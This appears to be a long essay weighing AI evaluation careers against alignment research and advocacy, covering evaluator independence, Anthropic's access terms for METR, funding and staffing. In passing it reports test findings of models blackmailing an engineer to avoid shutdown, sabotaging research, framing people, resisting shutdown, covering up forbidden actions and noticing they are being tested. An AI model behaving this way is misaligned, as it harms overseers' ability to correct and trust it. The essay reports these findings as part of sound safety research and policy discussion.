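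Alfour also objects that evaluators and companies share staff and friends. He notes that METR's chief executive had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, that two of Apollo's co-founders left for the AI startup Goodfire, and that several leaders of the UK institute came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He thinks these evaluators will share companies' blind spots, will want to look reasonable to their friends, and may hesitate to criticize a future employer.

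A commenter replied that financial regulators also hire from the firms they supervise, because few other people understand the subject. The commenter thought it would be better to criticize evaluators for what they have done than for whom they know. Alfour answered that people hide their bad decisions, so outsiders have to use weaker evidence such as personal connections. Both have a point, because a connection makes bias more likely without proving it. The damage is greatest if everyone in the field has the same connections. Another commenter suggested that people with no ties to this social circle form a competent evaluation group. The need for independence would also be an argument for evaluators to hire more people from auditing, aviation safety or medicine, even if they need time to learn about AI.

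The harshest criticism of METR came from Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, after Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Bank supervisors also have the power of the state, while Anthropic can tell METR to leave. METR has only about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and Gyges doubts that most of the 35 work directly on evaluations.

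Part of Gyges's financial argument is that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which he thinks could be worth millions of dollars. This seems a minor problem as long as METR uses the models only for research, since an evaluator can't test a model without running it. It would matter more if METR came to rely on free use for its other work, because a company could then threaten to withdraw it.

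The other part concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has put a lot of money and people into AI safety. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Gyges points out that Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and that its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving funded the organization from which METR split off, and several prominent METR employees used to work there. METR seems to have mostly cut the direct financial tie, but it has received $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving funded at the research institute RAND. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR, but admits there is no proof.

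None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and Gyges praises its candor. But an evaluator's findings are less useful if skeptics can easily explain them away. Because of these ties, people who think Anthropic is reckless could say that METR is too friendly to it, and people who think effective altruists exaggerate the dangers of AI could dismiss METR's warnings.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

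A month after Gyges's criticism, Anthropic set out its terms for working with METR. As 春夏冬 reports them, six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk. METR's other staff can't see what the six learn.

These terms are the most generous of three tiers. On the lowest tier, evaluators see only what Anthropic chooses to show them for a narrow question, and they need its approval to publish. On the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain kinds of information, but they can say whether they thought the removal was justified. METR, on the top tier, has publication rights similar to those on the middle tier and much more access.

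Before Anthropic's terms came out, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Many signatories work for evaluators, which would benefit from strong conditions, but they also include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and academics from several fields. The table compares the document's five conditions with Anthropic's terms.

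| The Forum's condition | Anthropic's terms for METR | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and control what they write. Companies don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings. | Evaluators can't hold shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. It can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions. | Mostly |
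| Companies embed several organizations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree. | Only METR has the top tier of access. SecureBio and Accenture have less, and Anthropic is talking to others, including Hugging Face. | Not yet |
| Evaluators are open about their methods, access and terms. They can speak directly to the board and publish evidence after a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests. | METR can publish its analysis and describe its access. Anthropic limits redactions to set categories but decides what falls within them. | Partly |
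| Companies don't retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators can count on funding even if they publish them. | METR and Anthropic are discussing a trial in which METR uses its own funds. The arrangement is voluntary. | Unclear |
| Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. | Access is similar to the internal risk team's, but excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. | Mostly |

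The restriction on sharing architecture details is probably the easiest to defend. Anthropic argues that METR also works with its competitors, that a leak would be damaging, and that these details seldom matter for assessing risk. When they do matter, Anthropic's staff can share them with internal approval. Anthropic still makes that decision, but in a dispute METR could at least name the specific information it had asked for.

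Anthropic's control over redactions is a more serious problem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) confirms that Anthropic has the final say on whether something belongs to a protected category. METR can object publicly, but readers then have to decide which organization to believe without seeing the evidence themselves.

Companies have removed less from evaluators' reports than they had the right to. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review of misalignment risk or cut any part of it. But according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers' conclusions didn't change while the company reviewed the text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic,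 Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from the redactions noted in the report, those companies also removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic was much stricter in November with METR's study of its research speed, when it could redact any non-public information. That right was broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier, perhaps because METR had begun the study in August. The subject may also have mattered more than the contract, since competitors would like to know how a company is speeding up its research. So the public may learn least about the automation of AI research, which some people consider the most important thing to check.

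The Forum's condition on retaliation may be the hardest for a company to meet on its own, since an evaluator that the company can dismiss always has some reason to be careful. Long contracts, independent funding and legal protection would help. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither source exists yet, so it is paying Accenture directly. Accenture would therefore do worse than METR on independence. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, so Accenture would put a lot of business at risk with a damning report. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

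### What employees can tell evaluators

An embedded evaluator learns a lot from conversations, so its access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. If a company fired a safety researcher for giving an evaluator confidential information, it could say the researcher had broken its rules, even if the researcher saw talking to evaluators as part of the job.

Outsiders couldn't tell who was right without seeing the evidence, and both accounts might be true. The company might have wanted its staff to work with evaluators but had a rule limiting what they could share, and the researcher might not have realized that the rule applied. A company with valuable secrets needs some rules like this.

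Either way, employees who had seen a colleague lose a job like this would probably volunteer less to evaluators. The Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation and call for candid one-on-one conversations with employees, but they don't explicitly protect those employees. Companies could reduce the problem by writing down in advance what staff may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

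### Access is not evidence

Even an evaluator with excellent access can reach a poor conclusion. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluators' results useful now that companies have promised them access. Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer at Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are assessing, and that results are hard to compare when everyone uses different methods, according to EconoTimes. Repeating a test may require the model's weights. An evaluator who tests only a model may also miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

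How much an evaluator learns also depends on the questions it asks. When SecureBio reviewed the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's February risk report, it had weaker rights than METR has now, since Anthropic could veto or redact the review. But 春夏冬 reports that SecureBio received the unedited report and 110 further pages, and that Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. An evaluator who had a company laptop but didn't know what to look for might have learned less.

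A company could also mislead a well-informed evaluator. In an earlier review of Anthropic's work on sabotage risk, METR acknowledged that it had to take many of the company's claims on good faith, and that its methods wouldn't be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance. METR's new arrangement probably comes closest to the second, where auditors see enough private information to rely less on what the company tells them. It is far from the highest level, where they could rule out serious deception. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors therefore overstates what METR can currently do, even apart from its lack of legal power.

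Cotra, writing for herself rather than for METR, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She doubts anyone can develop safety standards from private judgments, so she wants the evidence about risk to be public.

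This conflicts with Anthropic's plan, in which evaluators see confidential evidence and the public sees their reasoned conclusions. Some of the secrecy is justified because certain details would help attackers. But if the science is as immature as Cotra thinks, even honest and well-informed evaluators will sometimes be wrong, and other researchers will need to see the evidence to correct them.

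## Would the same people do more good in alignment research or advocacy?

Even a fully independent evaluator who saw all the evidence could only describe a danger, and someone else would have to remove it. Some critics think evaluators should work on removing dangers instead. Their argument is about opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a person gives up by taking a job. Someone who can design a good test for deception could perhaps also train models to deceive less, or explain to legislators why deceptive models are dangerous. An evaluation job could therefore do a lot of good and still be a mistake if the same person would have done more good elsewhere.

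The main alternatives are alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and advocacy, which here means campaigning for legal limits on AI.

### The case for working on alignment

The case for alignment research is that nobody has solved the problem yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that most current language models were pretty well aligned. He thought it would be a close call whether to trust what Claude 3 Opus or a median human would want after ideal reflection, but he was still very worried about future models.

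A year later, his colleague Lindsey (2026) gave a more specific reason to worry, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. If a company trains a model not to sabotage its users' code, but the training doesn't carry over to spreadsheets, the company has to discover and fix the spreadsheet problem separately, and do the same for each problem after that. Evaluators could keep finding such cases indefinitely, but only a better training method would stop new ones from appearing.

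### Alignment researchers need tests

However, alignment researchers have to test a method to know whether it works, and a narrow test can lead them to choose the wrong method. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic.

Kutasov and colleagues started from a problem found in testing. In fictional scenarios, models from several companies did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic audited for misalignment during training, and this behavior was one of several problems that came up. When Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it did so 22% of the time.

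Researchers first trained the model on thousands of examples in which an AI behaved well when faced with similar temptations. This only reduced misbehavior to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, rather than just ignoring the temptation, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

The training almost solved the problem on this test, but it did not reduce misalignment in Anthropic's broader automated audit, which used situations unlike the training examples. The model seems to have learned mostly how to behave in the kind of scenario it was trained on.

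Claude learned better from a very different set of conversations, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations matched the result from 85 million tokens of conversations in which Claude itself was tempted, and the model trained on advice also did best on the broader audit.

So two methods scored about the same on one test, and the researchers needed another test to discover that only one had made the model better in general. If they had relied on the first test, they would also have lost a warning sign, because training on a test can stop the bad behavior it measures without fixing the cause. For example, after Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the temptation scenarios, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5,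 which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

The researchers also tested which parts of their method mattered. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act. When the researchers skipped this step, misbehavior rose from about 1% to 19%. When they skipped an earlier step, in which Claude improved the questions, it rose only to 2%, an increase that could have been due to chance.

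This is strong evidence that alignment research needs good tests, but weaker evidence that it needs more evaluators. The tests were Anthropic's own, and perhaps alignment teams can write most of what they need. Unlike those teams, an outside evaluator can offer a private test that the developer has no way to train on. There is also room for better audits, since Kutasov and colleagues admit that theirs can't rule out situations in which Claude would do something catastrophic.

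Other researchers have come to rely more on measurement. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what happens inside models, used to try to reverse-engineer them as fully as possible. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team now picks measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal and tests its methods on them. He drew on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, in which a simple way of altering a model's internal activity worked better than complex methods. Without a task to compare the methods on, researchers might have kept preferring the complex ones.

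Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey wrote that the team now favors work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some members look for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, which matters more now that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning. Others investigate why models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. It is hard to say whether the people doing these investigations are alignment researchers or evaluators.

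AI may also change which of the two jobs needs more people. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude worked alone on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as violating people's privacy. For all ten, it found training methods that improved models' scores on the target benchmarks without making the models less capable.

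If AI can do this, a person whose job is to improve a known score may soon add very little. Checking whether the score still measures what it is supposed to would be more useful, since Anthropic's training on temptations had also greatly improved its target score. AI so far seems worse at this, judging by METR's experience with evaluations that models designed. But coming up with something like the advice data also takes insight, and alignment researchers who can do that may remain valuable for longer.

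### The case for campaigning

Gabriel Alfour, who advises ControlAI, wants evaluators to leave evaluation work and instead teach legislators and the public about superintelligence, the risk of extinction and the policies that could prevent it. He suggests doing this at ControlAI, but also mentions founding a new organization or working with groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development.

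Alfour thinks campaigners for new laws don't need more test results. Leading AI scientists have already signed a Center for AI Safety statement warning of human extinction, and ControlAI has found the statement more useful than technical results taken out of context. Alfour also thinks evaluators can't claim to be spreading the same warning. When he searched their websites for the word "extinction", he found it twice on METR's, once on Apollo's and nowhere on the UK institute's.

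One commenter on his essay suggested that people might prefer evaluation anyway because an evaluator who only explains facts can stay on good terms with everyone, while a campaigner risks conflict and polarization. If so, some people may be choosing evaluation because it is more comfortable. But polarization is also a downside of advocacy itself, and belongs under $d$ for that career, because a campaign that turned AI safety into a partisan cause could make its proposed laws harder to pass.

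Campaigners do use some test results. ControlAI cites the nonprofit Palisade Research's finding that models resisted being shut down, and Anthropic's finding that models resorted to blackmail. The blackmail result comes from the same line of testing that Kutasov and colleagues used to improve Claude's training, so this research provided both a vivid example for campaigners and a problem for alignment researchers to work on.

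Alfour could reply that a campaign needs only a few memorable results, and that neither of these came from the evaluators he criticizes. Another commenter, who mostly agreed with him, thought the money given to METR and Apollo would have done more good at Palisade or a similar organization. That is a reason to do a different kind of testing. Someone who wants to help campaigners should probably look for behavior that a legislator can understand in a minute, and work where they are free to publish it.

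It is also unclear how many evaluators would make good campaigners. In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't know how government works, including which agencies exist and how policy gets made. People mostly have to learn this through mentors and internships, because much of it isn't written down. Only a minority of the interviews were about governance, so this finding is tentative.

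Advocacy loses little when a good evaluator who would be a poor lobbyist works in evaluation, but it loses much more when the evaluator is one of the few people who understand the technology and can also work with politicians who disagree with them.

### How crowded are the fields?

The most detailed recent headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy. It classed three organizations as evaluation groups, with a total of 100 technical staff (50 at the UK AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo). The interpretability groups on its list had 122 people and the advocacy groups had 79. Counting everyone else in technical safety as an alignment researcher, which is generous, gives about 500 alignment researchers.

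These figures are rough because the author made an intuitive guess for each organization after looking at team pages, LinkedIn and published work. Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic aren't counted as evaluators, since the list put each company's technical staff into a single category, and all 40 of Anthropic's went under interpretability. A commenter noticed that the estimates for past years had risen since the previous edition, and thought the current total might also need to rise by 50 to 100%. The technical field had also been growing by about 21% a year. Evaluation was probably smaller than alignment research and roughly the same size as advocacy, but the count is too rough for a more precise comparison.

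Far more people want to do safety research than there are places for. MATS received about 2,200 applications for the summer 2026 cohort of its research fellowship, more than three times the number of technical staff in the 2025 count (MATS, 2026). A cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, so roughly one applicant in 18 gets in.

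Other programs are less selective. SPAR, which also matches people with mentors for research projects, accepted 13% of applicants to one or two projects in autumn 2025 and 20% of applicants to three to five. The number of applicants per project ranged from five to 249.

MATS Research's interviews suggest that acceptance rates can be low even when the field needs more people. Technical organizations mainly lacked senior people to supervise junior ones. Even those with money couldn't grow quickly, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well. So they tended to hire people who could already set a research direction and work alone, and these jobs can stay open while thousands of junior applicants look for work.

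So whether alignment research can absorb more people depends on who they are. Lindsey's remark about poor generalization suggests that the field badly needs new ideas. A senior researcher could contribute some and supervise several juniors, while another junior would mostly compete for existing supervision. AI may widen this difference. Many of MATS Research's interviewees expected less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, and more for people with the judgment to choose good projects and check what AI produces. These interviews covered technical safety work in general, so evaluation groups probably have the same problem.

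People who choose evaluation can also move into alignment research later. MATS Research found that frontier companies fill many safety engineering jobs from their existing staff, but may consider outsiders with specific expertise, such as in evaluating language models, for safety research. Someone who can't get an alignment job now might have a better chance after two years as an evaluator.

American government testing is most obviously short of money. Congress allocated $10 million to CAISI in its 2025 funding, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The think tank IFP put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimated that it needed at least $84 million a year for the AI readiness work the government had assigned it. Jay Obernolte, a congressman sponsoring a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, FedScoop reports.

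Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million ($161 million) for the AI Security Institute. This money adds to an existing budget and may cover several years, so it isn't directly comparable to CAISI's whole budget. But even spread over four years, it would be about $40 million a year, more than twice what CAISI has.

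Evaluation jobs in the US depend on funding, and CAISI also has problems that money alone won't solve. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* discusses a bill that would give it only a little more money but a secure legal basis, which might help it attract staff.

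So someone who thinks government testing is extremely important might do more for it as a campaigner than as a tester. IFP's estimate is $69 million above the current budget. If an evaluator costs $300,000 a year including computing and overheads (an illustrative figure), the extra money would pay for 230 people. A campaigner who raised the chance of getting it by one percentage point would add, on average, 2.3 evaluators for each year the funding lasted. CAISI would still have to find 230 good people, and it probably couldn't do so quickly, given the shortage of senior staff.

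### A worked example

A simple model shows how importance, crowding, personal fit and replaceability interact. Suppose a field gains the same amount each time it doubles in size, because people take the best opportunities first. Its total value $V$ then grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it, $n$. The marginal value of one more person is the field's importance, $I$, divided by its size:

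$$V(n) = I \ln n \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dV}{dn} = \frac{I}{n}$$

In an example with illustrative numbers, alignment research is three times as important as evaluation, but 450 people work on it, compared with 100 on evaluation. The person choosing between them would be an average evaluator but twice as good as the average alignment researcher.

The alignment job has plenty of applicants. If this person turns it down, an average researcher will take it and do half as much, so only half of the value depends on this person taking the job. The evaluation job is hard to fill, and only a tenth of the work would get done without them.

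| Step | Alignment research | Evaluation | Which is ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 900 | 300 | Alignment research |
| Divide by the number of people | 2.0 | 3.0 | Evaluation |
| Multiply by personal fit | 4.0 | 3.0 | Alignment research |
| Multiply by the share that depends on this person | 2.0 | 2.7 | Evaluation |

The lead changes at every step, so stopping early would give the wrong answer. Even the last line is uncertain, because it assumes that an alignment researcher who loses the job to this person does nothing useful instead. If the rejected researcher has a 50% chance of doing equally good work elsewhere, alignment research regains half of what it lost and rises to 3.0, while the same correction raises evaluation only to 2.85.

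Mistakes about headcount can matter just as much. If counting evaluators inside companies brings the total to 150, the marginal value of another evaluator falls from 3 to 2, the same as for another alignment researcher before adjusting for personal fit. Advocacy would score 3.75 if it were as important as evaluation and had 80 people, but a technical person who was a third as good at it as the average campaigner would add only 1.25.

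Disagreements about importance can outweigh all of this. If someone thinks alignment research is ten times as important as evaluation, alignment research scores 6.7 after crowding, while evaluation still scores 3. Alfour thinks evaluation does net harm, so he would give it negative importance, and on his view people who are better at it would do more harm.

The model's most serious flaw is that it treats the two fields as separate. Suppose an alignment method is useless until an evaluator has tested it, and each evaluator can test the work of four alignment researchers. The 100 evaluators can then keep up with only 400 of the 450 researchers, and the other 50 produce methods that nobody can rely on. One more evaluator would make the work of four more researchers usable, while one more researcher would add nothing. But if each evaluator can test the work of five researchers, there is enough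 testing for 500, so another researcher would be useful and another evaluator would add nothing.

In practice the relationship is less rigid, because alignment researchers test much of their own work and evaluators find dangers that companies can respond to in other ways. But a small change in how much testing each researcher needs could still reverse the ranking, and that amount can't be worked out from headcounts. Someone with offers from both fields could learn more by asking alignment teams what is holding them up. A team needs better tests if it has several promising methods and can't tell which of them work, and better methods if everything it tries fails good tests.

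## How have career advisers and funders ranked evaluation work, and why do they differ?

Career advisers and funders can ask many more teams what limits their work than someone choosing between these careers can. Their rankings also influence where people and money go. The best-known adviser is probably 80,000 Hours, a British charity. It has praised evaluation work since at least 2023 but doesn't rank it separately. It treats evaluation as part of several broader careers, and it has changed how it ranks those careers.

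### Where 80,000 Hours puts evaluation

In its 2023 review of technical safety research as a career, 80,000 Hours was excited by experimental work on safety standards at ARC Evals, now called METR. The current version, *AI safety technical research*, puts evaluation under "threat modelling", which includes showing that dangerous abilities are possible so that researchers can study them. That category covers both tests of what a model can do and tests of whether it would cause harm in practice.

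The same list includes interpretability, robustness and methods for controlling untrustworthy models, in no order of merit. 80,000 Hours warns that people in the field strongly disagree about which approaches will work. It does compare roles, and thinks research leads, who propose projects and set their direction, probably have more impact than the people who carry out the research. It thinks personal fit matters most.

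In August 2024, 80,000 Hours swapped the top two careers on its list, putting AI governance and policy first and technical safety research second. Its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gives nine reasons, the first of which is that many experts had become more excited about "technical AI governance". This field uses technical expertise to shape policy, and it includes evaluation work such as developing norms for testing models for dangerous capabilities.

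Most of the other reasons had little to do with testing. Governments seemed readier to act than a few years earlier, more jobs were opening up, and companies had begun to oppose safety rules. Governance could also help with misuse and other dangers besides misalignment. Even if researchers solved the technical problem, governments might still have to make sure every company used the solution.

It is hard to say whether this change moved evaluation up the list, because an engineer at METR could have counted as either a technical researcher or a governance specialist. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the boundary was blurry, but by 2026 it mostly classed evaluation as governance. Its *Technical governance* includes model evaluations and third-party auditing, and uses METR as its example of a group that audits what models can do. 80,000 Hours expects auditing jobs to become more common as governments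 introduce more rules.

80,000 Hours also says that policy organizations badly need people who can assess an evaluation report, and that a bachelor's degree in computer science may be enough for some of these jobs. But assessing evaluations for a legislator is different work from running them, so a shortage of people who can assess them doesn't mean that METR or Apollo is short of applicants.

80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* now has more than 20 entries and labels six of them "key bottleneck": technical governance, grantmaking, pandemic prevention, US electoral politics, expanding effective organizations and bringing more people into AI safety. Technical safety research and AI safety advocacy are listed without the label. Evaluation has no entry of its own. It is ranked only as part of technical governance, which also includes work on chip export controls and information security, so the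 list doesn't show whether 80,000 Hours would prefer another evaluator or another chip expert.

Its advice about jobs at AI companies is more hedged. In 2024 it thought some of these jobs might be among the best for reducing risk, even if most jobs at the same companies made things worse by speeding up AI. It considered safety research, security and some governance roles much more likely to do good than the rest. The experts it surveyed disagreed, even when they had similar views about the dangers. Its later review of technical governance calls the companies' internal governance work, including model evaluations, "critically important", because this work can affect what a company releases and what it tells regulators. But it tells readers to weigh the usual concerns about working there.

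By late 2026 the advice had become much more urgent and political. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin praises Governor Newsom's proposals, which include licensed independent evaluators with full access, and asks people to help get them passed. He also recommends pressuring AI companies as an underrated career, open to investigators, campaign organizers and employees willing to object. His colleague Luisa Rodriguez urges readers to spend 2027 working on AI safety and to apply for several jobs before Christmas. Evaluators matter in this advice, but mostly as organizations that campaigners should push for and founders should build.

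### What researchers preferred

McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked them, among other things, which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, and whether it could backfire. They were most excited about interpretability, governance research and black-box evaluations, which test a model's behavior without looking inside it.

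This puts evaluation near the top, but the sample was small, and McLean chose people partly because they were easy to reach. All of them took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. McLean also couldn't get an interview with anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That probably made evaluation look more popular than it was, since Barnett and Thiergart, who worked there, wrote one of the most thorough critiques of evaluation later that year.

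The interviews also ended before models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested, which is a particular problem for black-box evaluations.

### Two thirds of $28 million

People often judge what a funder believes by what it pays for. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), a post based on a few hours' review in October 2024 of the grants database of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), found $28 million in technical safety grants so far that year. About $19 million of that, or 68%, went to evaluations and benchmarks.

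Grants for everything else in technical safety seemed to be shrinking. They fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023, and the analyst projected $10.8 million for 2024. The analyst separated "direct" work, such as interpretability and control, from "investment" that helps only through its later effects, such as training people or reducing uncertainty. The analyst counted evaluation as investment and concluded that very few grants were directly aimed at making AI systems safe.

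The analyst used a rough method, removing policy grants and sorting the rest by topic, usually from the grant's name alone, and admitted that there were errors. Some grants are also hard to classify. For example, a project that tests whether a monitoring system can catch a misbehaving model is both an evaluation and research on control.

A grantmaker who worked on these grants at Open Philanthropy replied that they agreed with most of the analysis but that $28 million was a modest underestimate. The total wasn't directly comparable with earlier years because the year had two months left and some approved grants weren't on the website yet. The projection seems to account only for the missing months, since scaling ten months of non-evaluation grants up to twelve gives roughly $10.8 million.

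Most of the evaluation grants also came from a single request for proposals on language model benchmarks. A funder that runs one large request in a year will appear to favor its topic that year, but may have planned to fund something else the next.

Later figures suggest that evaluation's share of all the funder's AI safety money was below the 68% in the analysis. The funder now puts its 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $168 million. This broader category includes grants that the analyst couldn't see. The $19 million for evaluation in the analysis is about 11% of the broader total. The true share is probably higher, because some of the missing grants may also have been for evaluation.

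### From benchmarks to institutions

In 2025, Open Philanthropy ran a call for better capability evaluations and a separate one, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 other areas. The funder marked its eight favorite topics with a star. Several involved red-teaming, such as finding new jailbreaks, testing whether misaligned AIs could get around human oversight, and hiding bad behavior in a model to see whether standard safety training removes it.

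Open Philanthropy warned that the list was biased toward subjects its staff knew and wasn't meant to show which research was objectively most important. It also set a high bar for three topics, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

A year later, that kind of ambition had become much easier to fund. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announced $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization. The grant was the funder's largest ever for AI safety, and more than eight times the total that the 2024 analysis had counted for evaluation. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, had been one of the most senior people in government evaluation, as chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, before he left to work on alignment.

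But Coefficient Giving still supported evaluation. Its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Its staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is expanding its benchmarks. They also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Coefficient Giving doesn't say how much of the $1 billion goes to evaluation. Evaluation's share may well have fallen since 2024 while the amount rose.

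The funder's staff have also become more interested in seeing new organizations founded. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety projects, argues that every industry capable of serious harm needs institutions to keep it safe, such as aviation's certification authorities and crash investigators and finance's independent auditors.

Max Nadeau of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours that new teams can get $200,000 to $2 million without any preliminary results, and that teams with early results can ask for up to $20 million. The three gaps he most wants someone to fill are independent assessment of companies' safety claims, research on aligning much more powerful systems, and shared infrastructure for the whole field.

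Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the funder's grantmaking on AI governance and international policy, gave a more detailed list in an October interview that 80,000 Hours published. He called for organizations that evaluate frontier models independently, investigate incidents, verify companies' claims and hold companies accountable. He also wants specialist organizations, with one testing whether AI systems tend to lie or pursue hidden goals, another tracking whether people can still understand AI reasoning, and others studying how easily AI could help with a biological attack.

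Existing groups already do some of this work. Apollo tests for deception and SecureBio covers biology, but Muehlhauser seems to think such groups are too few or too small. He says many of these projects could attract substantial funding but lack people willing to build them. This is probably the most enthusiastic statement by a major funder about evaluation in 2026, though it applies mainly to people who could run an organization.

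Founders Pledge, which gives away far less, put a larger share of its money into testing. In the first half of 2026, three of its five grants were for evaluation. Those three were worth $763,000, about 66% of the roughly $1.16 million it granted, which is almost the same share as in the 2024 analysis. It paid FAR.AI and Apart Research to develop manipulation tests for the EU, and gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, whose data standard makes test results comparable across models and companies. The US government's testing center has adopted the standard.

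Founders Pledge spent the rest on protecting the institutions that use evaluations. It gave $100,000 to a British think tank for polling and media work to defend the UK's safety infrastructure, and about $300,000 to a group that coordinates some 130 organizations. It reasoned that testing capacity is useless if a government closes the body that relies on it. Founders Pledge is a small funder that looks for urgent gaps larger funders have missed, so its grants reflect what was missing in early 2026 more than a general view of evaluation.

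### What grants can show about a career

Someone choosing a career can't infer the value of one person's work from the size of a grant, because a grant pays for a whole project. Ten million dollars could pay for five researchers with a lot of computing power or for 40 policy analysts. Coefficient Giving has encouraged some grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, which makes technical projects look bigger without necessarily creating jobs.

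Philanthropists may also give less, or nothing, to work they consider excellent because someone else already pays for it. For example, the British government funds the AI Security Institute, and companies pay their own red-teamers.

Grants are more useful as evidence of what is scarce. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that the funder is limited mainly by its own staff's time. If so, adding capable people helps more than adding money, and somebody who can start an evaluation group may have a large counterfactual share $s$. But MATS still rejects most applicants to its fellowship, so the shortage must be mostly of people with experience or unusual ability. Coefficient Giving also thinks that many employees of frontier AI companies would have more impact by starting their own projects.

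These opinions are not independent. 80,000 Hours discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also supports several groups that do evaluation. Adam Gleave reviewed 80,000 Hours' article on technical research and was also one of McLean's 17 interviewees. The adviser, the funder and the researchers may recommend similar work partly because they have discussed it with each other for years.

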